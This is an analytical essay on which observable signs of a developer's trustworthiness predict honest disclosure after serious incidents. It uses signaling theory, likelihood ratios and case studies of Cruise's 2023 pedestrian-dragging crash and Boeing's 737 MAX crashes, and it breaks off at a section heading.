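# Which signs of a developer's trustworthiness predict honesty after a serious incident

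## What candor after an incident is, and how a signal could predict it

A developer is candid after a serious incident if it tells the people affected, the regulators and the public what happened, promptly, completely and accurately, and corrects whatever it got wrong. The developer may make aircraft, blood tests, driverless cars or AI models. A serious incident is one in which a product or system caused grave harm, came close to causing it, or gained unauthorized access to someone else's systems. Outsiders have to decide how far to trust a developer before anything has gone wrong, and they want to know which of the available facts they can rely on.

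The difficulty is that, just after an incident, the company holds the logs, the test results and the engineers who can interpret them. It also faces lawsuits, the loss of its license and a fall in its share price if the logs look bad. It therefore has the most information and the strongest reason to withhold it, and outsiders cannot easily check its account. Public bodies have the same problem. In 1989 a crush at Hillsborough Stadium in Sheffield killed 97 Liverpool soccer fans, and the police blamed unruly supporters. An independent inquiry did not find until 2012 that the police had covered up their own mistakes, as Lawless (2026) recounts in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*.

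A signal is a fact that outsiders can observe before an incident and take as evidence of how the company will behave afterward, such as a good reputation or a published safety policy. Testing whether any signal predicts candor requires a definition of candor precise enough to score and a way to measure how much evidence a signal provides.

### Five parts of candor

The UK's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*, which came out of the Hillsborough disaster, turns "tell the truth" into obligations that a court could enforce. The House of Commons passed it in July 2026; it was still a bill at the end of October, according to PoliticsHome's *The Hillsborough Law is not being scrutinsed enough* (2026). Clause 2 requires public authorities to tell an inquiry, without being asked, that they have relevant information. They must provide it, draw attention to whatever is likely to matter most, and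 correct errors and omissions they discover later. They must act "expeditiously" and "without favour to their own, or another person's, position". Anyone who breaches the duty in order to impede an inquiry faces up to two years in prison. The duty also binds some private firms, such as those with legal responsibility for the health and safety of the people an incident affected.

Together with some American rules, the bill suggests five things to score:

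1. Speed: how soon after learning of the incident did the company tell those who needed to know?
2. Completeness: did it tell everything important that it knew, including the worst of it?
3. Unprompted disclosure: did it speak before a journalist, regulator, victim or outside researcher forced it to?
4. Accuracy: were its statements true, and did it correct the ones that were not?
5. Cooperation: did it help investigators, or make them fight for each document?

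A company can do well on one part and badly on another, and a single grade would hide this. It is better to judge each part separately, as met, partly met or not met.

Speed is harder to judge than it looks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule *Completeness and accuracy of information* (1987) gives license holders two working days to report information with significant implications for public safety. The Department of Justice's *Criminal Division Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (May 2025) sets no fixed limit, only a "reasonably prompt" standard that the company must prove it met. Early accounts are often wrong, so speed and accuracy can conflict. The department still encourages companies to come forward before they have finished an internal investigation. On that view, an honest early mistake doesn't damage a company's candor, provided that the company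 corrects it quickly and makes the correction as visible as the mistake was.

Completeness is harder to judge, since an account can mislead even if every sentence in it is true. A company may bury the one page that matters among ten thousand others, which is presumably why the British bill requires authorities to point it out. A company may also commission an inquiry but restrict what it can examine. The Seaboard Report (SEC, 2001) lists the questions the US securities regulator considers when deciding how leniently to treat a company, including whether anyone limited the scope of the company's internal review.

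Prosecutors reward unprompted disclosure, so they have a detailed test for it. Under the policy that now covers the whole Justice Department, a company must report misconduct that the authorities don't already know about and that it had no earlier duty to report to them. It must also come forward reasonably promptly and before there is an imminent threat of exposure, according to a summary by the law firm Debevoise, *DOJ Announces Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026). A company whose own employee reached the government first can still qualify, but it must report as soon as reasonably practicable, and at most 120 days after the employee's internal complaint, according to another law firm's summary, Paul Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*.

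Two of these conditions need adjusting for a wider purpose. Prosecutors give no credit for a report that the law required, but the report still tells the people affected what happened. It therefore seems fair to count it as unprompted if no outsider forced the matter, though the legal requirement partly explains it. Outsiders also often can't see an imminent threat of exposure, so a company that hears a newspaper is about to publish and posts its own account an hour earlier will look better than it should.

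In the American texts, cooperation requires more than answering questions. Under the 2025 policy, a company should disclose relevant facts "even when not specifically asked to do so", and tell prosecutors about evidence it does not hold. The SEC likewise considers whether a company volunteered information that the agency's staff had not requested and might never have found.

The Seaboard Report came out of a case in which a company did nearly all of this. A controller at a subsidiary had caused false entries in the parent company's books and covered them up. Within a week of learning of it, internal auditors had done a preliminary review and told management, who told the board's audit committee. The board hired an outside law firm. Four days later the company dismissed the controller, and the next day it told the public and the SEC that it would restate its accounts. It handed over its interview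 notes and claimed no legal privilege over the facts it had found. The SEC took no action against it, and the share price did not fall. But candor is easier when no one has been injured, as in this accounting case, and the regulator had picked the case as a model.

### Detection is not disclosure

All five parts concern what a company does with what it knows. A company that does not look for problems can score perfectly because it has nothing to report. Under the nuclear rule, for example, a license holder breaches the duty to notify only if it withholds information that it has itself identified as significant. The SEC distinguishes looking for misconduct (self-policing) from disclosing it (self-reporting), and separately considers how the misconduct came to light and who uncovered it.

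Suppose two companies each have ten serious incidents in a year. One monitors its systems closely, detects eight and discloses six. The other barely monitors, detects two and discloses both. The second company disclosed a larger share of what it knew, but the public learned about more incidents from the first. A raw count of disclosures is also misleading, because a long list may come from bad products or from good monitoring. Any assessment of candor therefore needs to record separately who found each incident and whether the company had the means to find it.

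### The signals on offer

Outsiders commonly rely on six kinds of evidence. The most familiar is reputation, which could predict either honesty or concealment, because a respected company loses more than a disreputable one both by being caught lying and by confessing. Published commitments include codes of conduct and, among AI companies, safety frameworks, which state the risks a company tests for and what it will do at set thresholds. Past openness means how the company handled earlier, usually smaller failures.

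Outside oversight and protection for staff who speak up work differently, by making concealment less likely to succeed and so less tempting. A regulator with its own access to the data may learn of an incident even if the company doesn't disclose it, and an employee who can complain without losing their job may report it. These measures could improve candor even in a company whose managers are no more honest than average.

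Legal and financial incentives are the sixth kind. The Department of Justice announced in March 2026 that it will decline to prosecute companies that disclose misconduct, cooperate and put things right, with limited exceptions for aggravating circumstances. A company that reports in good faith but doesn't meet the strict definition of disclosure can still get 50 to 75 percent off the low end of the fine range. One that never reports and cooperates only later can get at most 50 percent off. These reductions are large sums for some defendants, but they matter only where there may have been a crime, and many serious incidents involve none. Debevoise points out that telling only a regulator generally does not qualify. A company can also satisfy prosecutors without saying much to the people it harmed.

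### Why a signal has to cost something

The company controls much of this evidence, and a company that intends to hide its failures has a strong incentive to look like one that doesn't. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gives economists' standard account of when such a signal can be believed. In its example, an employer cannot tell good workers from poor ones before hiring them. Poor workers are worth 1 to the employer and good workers are worth 2. Schooling doesn't change either value, but it is easier for good workers. The effort, time and money needed for *y* units of schooling total *y* for a poor worker and only *y*/2 for a good one.

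Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of schooling, *y*\*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching the threshold then raises a worker's pay by 1. A poor worker would have to spend *y*\* to reach it, which isn't worthwhile if *y*\* is more than 1, while a good worker would spend only *y*\*/2, which is worthwhile if *y*\* is less than 2. If the threshold is between 1 and 2, only the good workers get the schooling, so the employer can use it to sort workers perfectly even though they learned nothing from it.

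A signal distinguishes two groups only if sending it is a greater burden for one than for the other. If schooling were equally hard for both groups of workers, both would make the same choice and the diploma would distinguish nobody. The same applies to companies. A lavish safety conference is expensive, but it is as expensive for a deceitful company as for an honest one. A promise to be open is easy for either to make, at least on the day they make it. A contract that lets an outside body inspect the company's logs and publish what it finds without permission affects the two differently. A company that would have told the truth anyway gives up little by signing, but one that was counting on concealment could lose an enormous amount.

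Spence also found stable situations in which everyone acquires the signal, so it doesn't distinguish one person from another. He described such signals as "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information". Safety policies could easily become uninformative in the same way. Once customers and investors expect a policy, a company without one looks odd, so every company writes one.

Spence also pointed out that a signal can be informative about one quality and useless for another, because how hard it is to send may depend on the one and not the other. A technically excellent safety framework is easier to write for a company with excellent safety researchers, so it is some evidence of their ability, but not of whether the company's lawyers will let them speak after an accident. Spence used the word "signal" only for things an applicant can change, and called fixed attributes, such as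 a police record, "indices". A company's past disclosures are also fixed, because even if it starts behaving better tomorrow, it cannot go back and report a failure that it hid three years ago.

The analogy has limits. Spence assumed that job seekers enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signaling, whereas a large company deals with the same regulators and customers for decades. His later lecture, *Signaling in Retrospect and the Informational Structure of Markets* (2001), adds that signaling is uncomplicated when both sides want accurate information to pass between them. Most of a company's signals date from ordinary times, when it and its customers share an interest in a safe product. After an accident, they may no longer share an interest in a full account of it.

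### How much a signal is worth

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly a signal predicts candor. It is the share of candid companies that show the signal, divided by the share of other companies that show it. An observer who sees the signal takes their initial probability that the company will be candid, expresses it as odds, and multiplies by the ratio to get the new odds, which are unchanged if the ratio is 1.

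In an invented example, 100 companies would be candid after an incident and 100 would not, so the starting probability of candor is 50 percent. If 80 of the candid companies and 70 of the others publish a safety framework, then 80 of the 150 companies with a framework are candid, or about 53 percent. An observer who reads a framework and approves of it has learned almost nothing about whether the company would be candid. If only 20 of the others had published one, 80 of the 100 companies with a framework would be candid, and the probability would rise to 80 percent.

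| Invented example | Candid companies with the signal | Other companies with the signal | Likelihood ratio | Chance of candor if the signal is present | Chance of candor if it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone publishes | 80% | 70% | 1.14 | 53% | 40% |
| Mostly candid companies publish | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |

The share of candid companies that publish is the same in both rows, so that figure alone cannot show whether the signal is useful. As the last column shows, when nearly everyone publishes, having a framework raises the probability of candor by three points and lacking one lowers it by ten, so a common signal is more informative when it is missing.

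The probability also depends on how common candor is. If only one company in five is candid, even the strong signal raises the probability to just 50 percent. The combined effect of several signals depends on whether they are independent. Three independent signals with a ratio of 2 each would together multiply the odds by eight, raising a probability of 50 percent to 89 percent. But if one communications department produces all three, and they always appear together, they count as a single signal, and the probability rises to only 67 percent.

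### Why famous scandals cannot settle it

Real likelihood ratios require two shares, but people naturally study the subject by collecting notorious cover-ups and looking for what the companies had in common, which yields only one. This is selection on the outcome, which means studying only cases picked for how they ended. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) shows what can go wrong, with an example from development economics. Scholars had studied five fast-growing economies, most often Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico, and noticed that all five governments tightly controlled organized labor. Many concluded that repressing labor helps an economy grow.

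Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with growth per head between 1960 and 1982. Among the East Asian countries, repression seemed linked to growth, statistically accounting for 56 percent of the variation. In the wider sample, which included slow-growing countries, it accounted for only 7 percent, and the slope was slightly negative. Many stagnant countries had repressed labor just as hard. Geddes cautioned that such a simple test could not disprove the theory, but it did show that the five success stories were not good evidence for it.

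The same error is possible here. To learn whether a sign predicts candor, we need to compare companies that had a serious incident, including the ones that owned up. If nine out of ten companies in famous cover-ups had an impressive code of ethics, that wouldn't show that such codes are worthless or a warning sign, because perhaps nine out of ten candid companies, or all of them, had one too. Bueno de Mesquita and Fowler (2021) discuss this error in "Correlation Requires Variation", a chapter of *Thinking Clearly with Data*.

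Relying on well-known cases makes matters worse, because they are mostly concealments that failed. A company that discloses a fault early and fixes it seldom causes a scandal, and one that successfully conceals a fault never does.

A single company that showed the signal and then was not candid after an incident is still enough to refute the claim that the signal guarantees candor. Collier and Mahoney argue in *Insights and Pitfalls* that some criticism of case studies rests on misunderstandings about what the cases are being compared with. A close account of one incident, such as the one in October 2023 when a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian, can also show who decided what to leave out, which a table of companies would not record. Estimating the two shares in a likelihood ratio requires studies of many companies, and even those cannot count incidents that nobody outside the company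 ever heard about.

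## Cruise and the pedestrian dragged in October 2023

At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a driver in downtown San Francisco hit a woman in a crosswalk and fled. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, ran over her and stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so it tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at roughly 7 miles an hour. More than 100 Cruise employees learned of the dragging before the company met officials the next morning. None of those employees mentioned it at any of that day's meetings with officials. The public first read about it on October 6, in a Forbes article quoting a local politician.

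The most detailed account comes from Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise and GM hired on October 25 to examine what Cruise had told regulators. The firm interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors and reviewed more than 205,000 documents. Cruise published the firm's report in January 2024 and filed it with the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services (Cruise, 2024).

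### What an observer could see in September 2023

Cruise had carried passengers in driverless cars in San Francisco since September 2021 and had charged fares since June 2022. It had published a safety report, and GM, which owned about 79 percent of Cruise, had told investors that safety would determine how fast it expanded. By Cruise's count, its cars drove more than five million miles before one of them injured a pedestrian. According to Transport Topics' *Cruise Admits to Falsifying Report Over 2023 Crash*, the CPUC had recently given Cruise permission to carry paying riders, which extended an earlier, more limited paid service.

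Cruise was also combative. That summer it ran full-page newspaper advertisements headed "Humans are terrible drivers". San Francisco's transport and fire officials opposed its expansion, complaining that driverless cars got in the way of emergency crews. In August, a week after the CPUC's decision, a Cruise car collided with a fire truck, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked the company to halve its fleet.

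GM also had a relevant record. In 2015 it signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, in which prosecutors file a charge but suspend it while the company meets set conditions. GM admitted that it had failed to disclose a safety defect in an ignition switch to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and had misled consumers about it. It has acknowledged 15 deaths from the defect.

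Outside oversight looked strong. Since 2021 NHTSA had required makers of automated cars to report certain crashes in writing within a day and update the report on the tenth day. The DMV and the CPUC could each suspend Cruise's permits.

### What Cruise knew, and when

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Cruise a 14-second video that showed the other driver's car, a Nissan, hitting the woman but ended before the dragging. Early news stories blamed the Cruise car and left out the Nissan. More than 200 employees joined an online "war room" that night and the next day, and Quinn Emanuel found that they focused almost entirely on correcting the press coverage. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, wanted to approve anything that went to the media, and made a four-second clip that showed only the Nissan's impact. At 12:53 a.m. Cruise issued a statement about the Nissan that didn't mention the dragging.

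The company's leaders probably did not know about the dragging yet. A contractor at the scene had photographed a trail of blood, but Quinn Emanuel found no conclusive evidence that anyone else at Cruise understood that night what had happened. At 3:45 a.m. Matt Wood, the director of systems integrity, told the war room, which then had 77 members, that the car had driven on for one or two car lengths after stopping. When a colleague asked whether the woman was underneath it at the time, Wood replied, "I believe so." The full video, 45 seconds long with nine camera views, had been ready since 2:14 a.m., but Cruise's system did not alert anyone until 6:28.

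Managers discussed the dragging at a crisis meeting at 6:00 a.m., and senior leaders did so again at 6:45. They decided to leave the public statement as it was. One participant recalled the reasoning that Cruise would lose credibility if it edited a statement it had already agreed on. In a message about the meeting, an employee wrote that the leaders were leaning toward not sharing more "unless we're backed into a corner".

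### What officials and reporters heard

Cruise usually played regulators a video of an accident and waited for questions, which employees called letting the video "speak for itself". Quinn Emanuel's reconstruction shows that on October 3 this method produced very different results from one audience to the next.

| Audience on October 3 | Video | What Cruise employees said about the dragging |
|---|---|---|
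| Mayor's office, morning | Full video, with connection problems | Nothing |
| NHTSA, 10:30 a.m. | Full video, interrupted before the dragging; complete copy at 1:40 p.m. | Nothing |
| DMV and highway patrol, 11:30 a.m. | Disputed, but probably the full video with connection problems; complete copy on October 13 | Nothing |
| CPUC, by phone, about 12:30 p.m. | None; complete copy on October 19 | Nothing |
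| City transport agency, police and fire departments, 3:30 p.m. | Full video, played several times without problems | Confirmed it when an official asked |
| Reporters, into the afternoon | A 21-second clip that left out the dragging | That the car had stopped immediately after impact |

Before the meeting, an NHTSA official had asked by email for information on how the car moved "following impact". Notes from Cruise's preparatory call show that a deputy general counsel considered the second movement the "biggest issue candidly", and the team prepared an answer in case someone raised it. During the meeting, Wood's home internet connection kept failing. At least two attendees recalled that he also paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Either Wood or an NHTSA official remarked that driving on with a person trapped under the car would be the worst possible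 response. The remark was probably about the rescue, but nobody from Cruise added that the car had done this. Afterward, a Cruise lawyer told a colleague that the video had cut out before the car moved again.

The DMV's director was at Cruise's offices that day for a previously scheduled meeting about expanding Cruise's fleet. Most of the Cruise employees who remembered the presentation said it included the full video. DMV officials and one Cruise employee remembered otherwise, and a forensic search of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel also heard secondhand that an attendee had said something like "we dodged a bullet", out of relief that the DMV hadn't noticed the dragging.

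The afternoon meeting with city agencies showed how much the connection problems mattered. After watching the video, an official asked whether the car was moving with the woman under it, and Cruise's employees said yes. Two of the four employees had never seen the full video, and one compared the moment the car started moving again to a "jolt of lightning".

Connection problems don't explain what Cruise told the press. Its communications staff didn't know the statement that the car had stopped immediately was false when they drafted it, but they kept giving it to reporters after the leadership meeting at which executives discussed the dragging. When a Forbes reporter asked about the dragging on October 5, Cruise decided not to answer. Its head of communications took the view that the company had "no obligation to share anything with the press". The false statement stayed in the communications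 plan until October 13, when a lawyer objected to it.

The written reports to NHTSA were also incomplete. The form required "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal, who told Quinn Emanuel that he didn't know about the dragging, drafted the one-day report and sent it for approval to two lawyers who had discussed the car's second movement that morning. The revised draft changed the Nissan "launching" the woman to "deflecting" her, but still left out the dragging. Cruise filed it at 2:37 p.m., an hour after sending NHTSA the video. The same paralegal filed the ten-day report, which stated that there were no updates, without a lawyer's review. Cruise first described the dragging in a written report to NHTSA on November 3, after GM had urged it to.

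When the DMV asked for a longer recording on October 10, Cruise waited three days and then showed one without the camera angles that most clearly captured the impact and the second movement. Officials insisted on the 45-second version, and Cruise uploaded it that day. On October 24 the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, noting that it had learned of the second movement from another government agency. Cruise first acknowledged the dragging publicly in a blog post that morning, 22 days after the crash. The post also claimed that the company had "proactively shared information" with its regulators, including the full video. The Drive's *GM's Cruise Will Pay a Measly $112K to Put Robotaxis Back* reports that Cruise later removed the post.

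### Poor judgment or deception

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. It concluded that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead them. Its best argument is that a company planning to hide the dragging would be unlikely to send the full video to NHTSA the same day, or play it repeatedly to city officials who could talk to the DMV.

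That is a good argument against a plan to hide the dragging from every regulator. It is weaker against a lesser concealment, in which employees answer if asked and otherwise hope nobody notices. The prepared answers and the reports of relief after the DMV meeting fit this, though they also fit a badly run company following its usual routine. And Cruise sent NHTSA the video because NHTSA had asked for it.

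Three later settlements bear on the question to different degrees, and the first was with the CPUC. The CPUC's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling Ordering Cruise LLC* (2023) alleged that Cruise had withheld a full account for 15 days and then misled the public in its blog post. It noted that a company can break the rule against misleading the commission without intending to. According to a CPUC ruling (2024), Cruise offered $75,000, and a judge refused its request for mediation. In June 2024 the commission settled for $112,500, which Claims Journal (2024) described as the maximum penalty, at $7,500 for each of the 15 days. Because the violation did not require intent, the settlement neither supports nor contradicts Quinn Emanuel.

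In NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed on September 26, 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. NHTSA asserted in the order that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both of the incomplete reports. Cruise did not expressly admit this.

The federal investigation of Cruise became public as the law firm's report came out, according to Liedtke (2024), in *GM is facing a Justice Department investigation*. In November 2024, Cruise entered a deferred prosecution agreement and admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence the investigation", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. It agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance program and report to prosecutors every year for three years.

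Cruise's admission contradicts the law firm's conclusion about intent, at least for the written report. Prosecutors relied on almost the same facts as the firm. They too accepted that employees had tried to show NHTSA the video and that technical trouble had prevented the crucial part from playing, but they drew a different inference from the report that Cruise filed a few hours later. No court tested that inference, and a company may admit to a charge because a trial would cost it more. Still, Cruise had good reason to resist admitting intent, and its law firm had given it the argument for doing so. The admission therefore deserves more weight than the firm's conclusion about the written report, while the evidence about the meetings remains mixed.

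Cruise's conduct toward the press is easier to judge. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that Cruise clearly misled the public and that at some point this became intentional. He thinks the law firm's own evidence supports this but that the firm softened its conclusion. The messages from the morning of October 3 support his view, since they show that senior leaders knew about the dragging, considered correcting the public account and chose not to.

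The three penalties came to about $2.1 million, much less than the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist's *Cruise Fined $112,500 by CPUC Over Pedestrian Dragging Incident* (2024). The suspension did more harm to Cruise, which stopped driverless service everywhere, recalled 950 driving systems and cut 24 percent of its staff.

### The limits of an inquiry the company pays for

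Quinn Emanuel represented both Cruise and GM. Smith objects that the firm quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but disclosed none of GM's, and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. The firm concluded that Cruise largely operated independently of GM, its parent. But it also found that Cruise added the dragging to its November report at GM's urging, and it did not name anyone at GM or quote any messages. Readers therefore cannot tell when GM learned of the dragging or why it did not step in until weeks later.

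Quinn Emanuel disclosed several other limits. It did not interview any of the regulators, so where their memories differed from those of Cruise's employees, it had only one side's witnesses and documents. It did not examine whether the cars were safe. It also lost two potential witnesses because of the layoffs. According to notes from Cruise's earlier internal review, one remote operator had seen and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of them only after the layoffs, and one declined an interview while the other didn't reply. Their evidence might have shown that someone at Cruise knew of the second movement on the night of the crash.

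San Francisco raised some of these problems with the CPUC. In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2024), the city argued that the reports Cruise had commissioned were not accurate or complete. It also rejected Cruise's meeting with city agencies as proof of good faith. The city had asked for an independent investigation, but the commission declined and relied on the law firm's report, according to SFist.

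Even so, nearly all the damaging evidence about Cruise comes from that report. The firm had unlimited access to Cruise's staff and documents, quoted embarrassing messages in full and investigated the company's dealings with the press, which Smith notes it apparently hadn't been asked to do. Prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for the investigation and for publishing it. An outsider can reasonably rely on the firm's timeline, much of which is based on messages written at the time, but be more cautious about its judgment of its clients' motives. An outsider can't infer anything about GM from the firm's silence on it.

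### How Cruise scores, and what had pointed that way

On the five parts of candor, Cruise did best where it had only to report that a crash had occurred.

| Part of candor | Judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Partly met | Cruise began alerting agencies about three hours after the crash, but the DMV and CPUC waited until October 13 and 19 for the full video |
| Completeness | Not met | Employees did not volunteer the dragging at any meeting on October 3, and two federal reports left it out |
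| Unprompted disclosure | Not met | Cruise volunteered the crash, but the dragging came out through a video NHTSA had requested, city officials' questions and Forbes |
| Accuracy | Not met | Cruise told reporters that the car had stopped immediately after its leaders knew otherwise, and took three weeks to correct the public account |
| Cooperation | Partly met | Cruise disputed the need for a federal investigation, but later gave prosecutors witnesses and privileged documents |

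The mileage figures and the safety report were evidence, at most, of how well the cars drove, not of Cruise's candor. A company whose cars had never injured a pedestrian had never had to disclose such an injury to the public. The permits were no better as a guide to candor, and they gave Cruise something to lose. On the day it briefed the DMV, Cruise was hoping to win approval for a larger fleet.

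Cruise's quarrels with the city and its advertisements about human drivers correctly hinted that it would not be candid after a serious incident. Executives showed the same defensiveness on the night of October 2, when they were so intent on proving the Nissan driver's guilt that they treated everything else as a distraction. But plenty of companies fight with local officials, and a single case can't show whether candid companies do it less. GM's record is even harder to interpret. In the one episode that Quinn Emanuel described, GM pushed Cruise to correct its report, although an observer might have expected GM to encourage concealment because its ignition-switch case had involved the same failure toward the same agency.

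Outside oversight shortened Cruise's concealment but did not make the company candid. Cruise dealt with several agencies that talked to each other, and its staff regarded the city's transport agency as a frequent public adversary. That agency saw the video without interruption on October 3, and a city politician told Forbes about the dragging the next day.

Cruise engineers reported the dragging promptly and without apparent fear, and one checked that Wood would raise it at the crisis meeting. Because they were open, senior leaders had the facts within hours, but those leaders still decided what to tell the public. Luu, a software engineer who published detailed notes on the report, thinks Cruise was probably more transparent than most major technology companies would have been. If so, an observer should have started with a low expectation of candor, whatever signs of trustworthiness Cruise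 had shown.

The best warning may have been in Cruise's reports on smaller crashes. When Cruise reviewed its other NHTSA filings, it found four reports on low-speed crashes without severe injuries that lacked necessary details about what its driving system had done. A former self-driving car executive quoted by Luu suggested that companies handle incidents badly if they can cover up the small ones until a big one happens. The four omissions don't prove a cover-up, and outsiders could not easily have spotted them in the original reports. San Francisco later asked the CPUC to set standards for obtaining complete video and audio of crashes, partly so that officials could check what companies told them.

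## Boeing after the 737 MAX crashes and the 2024 door plug failure

Boeing's record is longer than Cruise's and includes a second test of its honesty after a serious incident. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In January 2021, Boeing settled a criminal charge through a three-year agreement in which it promised prosecutors, among other things, an effective compliance program. On January 5, 2024, two days before the agreement was due to end, a panel blew out of the side of another MAX in flight.

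### What Boeing's pilots withheld before the crashes

The MAX was a more fuel-efficient version of the 737, with larger engines that made its nose pitch up during a tight, high-speed turn. Airline pilots would rarely fly such a turn, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) could have refused to certify an airplane that handled badly in one. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically adjusts the horizontal tail to push the nose down. At first MCAS could activate only between Mach 0.6 and 0.8. Boeing later widened the range to between Mach 0.2 and 0.8, which covered nearly all of normal flight, including the minutes after takeoff. In both crashes, a sensor gave a false reading of the wing's angle to the oncoming air, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down.

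Boeing admitted what happened next in the *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* it signed with the Department of Justice in 2021. One group at the FAA decided whether the MAX was fit to fly, and another decided how much extra training 737 pilots would need. Boeing wanted the training group to require no more than a few hours' course on a computer or tablet. Requiring time in a flight simulator would have made the MAX less attractive to airlines, and Boeing estimated that it would have cost the company $243.6 million. Boeing told the airworthiness group that MCAS now worked at low speeds, but it did not correct its 2015 statement to the training group that MCAS worked only in the high-speed turn.

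In November 2016 Boeing's chief technical pilot for the MAX saw MCAS activate at low speed in a simulator. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)", and the colleague replied that nobody had told them. What he had told the regulators was an honest mistake at that point, but neither man corrected it. The chief pilot then twice reminded the FAA to delete MCAS from its training report, saying it operated far outside normal flight. The FAA published the report without MCAS in July 2017, and the airlines' manuals also omitted it.

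All of this happened before the first crash, so it is not evidence either way about Boeing's candor after an incident. It does explain why Boeing stood to lose money by being candid. A full account of MCAS would have raised the question of why pilots had never heard of it, and an honest answer would have threatened the cheap pilot training that Boeing had used to sell the airplane.

### From the Lion Air crash to the grounding

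Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. *Proposed Alternative Statement of Facts* (Ryan, Babu and colleagues, 2024), a court filing by relatives of the people killed in the two 737 MAX crashes, reproduces much of the evidence about the months that followed.

Boeing warned airlines in a November 6 bulletin that a false sensor reading could make the airplane repeatedly push its nose down, and that the movement could start again five seconds after a pilot countered it. Pilots could stop it for good with two cutout switches. The warning was useful and fairly quick, but neither the bulletin nor the emergency directive that the FAA issued the next day mentioned MCAS.

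The system's name became public about a week later. On November 13, the press reported that Boeing had known of a potential danger in a flight-control feature and had not told the airline (Sherman, 2018, *Boeing Didn't Disclose 737 Safety Problem Before Lion Air Crash*). That day Dennis Muilenburg, Boeing's chief executive, said on television that the company had been "very transparent on providing information" and that the procedure was already in the training manual. A week later, the Los Angeles Times (2018) reported that airlines were still eager for details of the system.

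Boeing maintained that pilots didn't need to know about MCAS because the remedy for a runaway tail stabilizer was the same whatever caused it. This has some merit, since the bulletin did describe the symptoms and the remedy. But Boeing assumed that a crew would recognize the problem within about four seconds, even though in 2012 one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to react to an unintended MCAS activation in a simulator and had failed to recover. Ryan and colleagues, citing the House of Representatives' investigation, say that Boeing told neither the FAA nor its customers about this. The bulletin was also indirect about a cockpit alert meant to warn that two sensors disagreed. Boeing had supplied the alert as standard, but it worked only on the MAX airplanes whose buyers had paid for an optional indicator, fewer than 20 percent of the total. In *737 MAX Updates* (2019),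 Boeing maintained that no recommended pilot action depended on the alert, and promised to make it work on every MAX.

On November 27, Boeing officials met with the American Airlines pilots' union. One Boeing official described MCAS as "just a little bit of software". A union official answered that the Lion Air crew "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

That evening Boeing published a statement about the crash. By then an internal safety board had found that unintended MCAS activation was an "airplane safety issue" that needed fixing, and Boeing's engineers had concluded that they should redesign the software. Muilenburg had known of the board's finding since about November 15. Early drafts of the statement mentioned a software update. According to the SEC's findings, as reported by Cooley PubCo (2022), a law firm's blog, Muilenburg complained in an email that "we are spending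 too much time playing defense" when the share price was down more than 11 percent. After seeing a draft of the investigators' preliminary report, he asked for facts from it to be added to the statement and suggested removing the mention of the redesign.

The published version of Boeing's statement did not mention MCAS. It went through Lion Air's maintenance logs in detail, as CAPA's *Boeing releases statement on Lion Air Flight 610 preliminary report* (2018) shows, and assured passengers that the MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". Boeing's share price rose 4.8 percent, but an official at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American accidents and was helping with this one, complained that the choice of facts led readers to Boeing's conclusion.

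Regulators knew more than the public did. The FAA had also concluded that MCAS needed a redesign and that the fleet could keep flying meanwhile, though it wanted the work done much sooner, so Boeing did not hide the defect from its regulator. But the FAA's training group still didn't know how it had come to approve manuals that left out MCAS. The colleague who had received the 2016 message, by then chief technical pilot himself, told an official in the group that he had been unaware of the low-speed activation. He also caused Boeing to give the group a presentation saying that both sides had "discussed and agreed on" removing mention of MCAS. This was literally true, but it omitted that the FAA had agreed on the basis of false information.

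Boeing's lawyers found the message in January 2019, while gathering documents for a Justice Department investigation. They told Muilenburg, who considered it "concerning" but did not try to find out more. On January 16 he told the board for the first time that Boeing was working on the software, and described the work as "exploring potential" enhancements. The engineers had decided on a redesign two months earlier.

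On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the fleet on March 13, after several other countries had done so and Boeing had shown it data on how similar the two flights were. In April, an analyst asked Muilenburg how the problem had slipped past Boeing's engineers and the FAA. He answered that there was "no surprise or gap" in the certification process. By then, an internal review had found that Boeing had no document explaining why it had left MCAS out of the manuals, and Muilenburg knew about the 2016 message.

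### How far up the knowledge went

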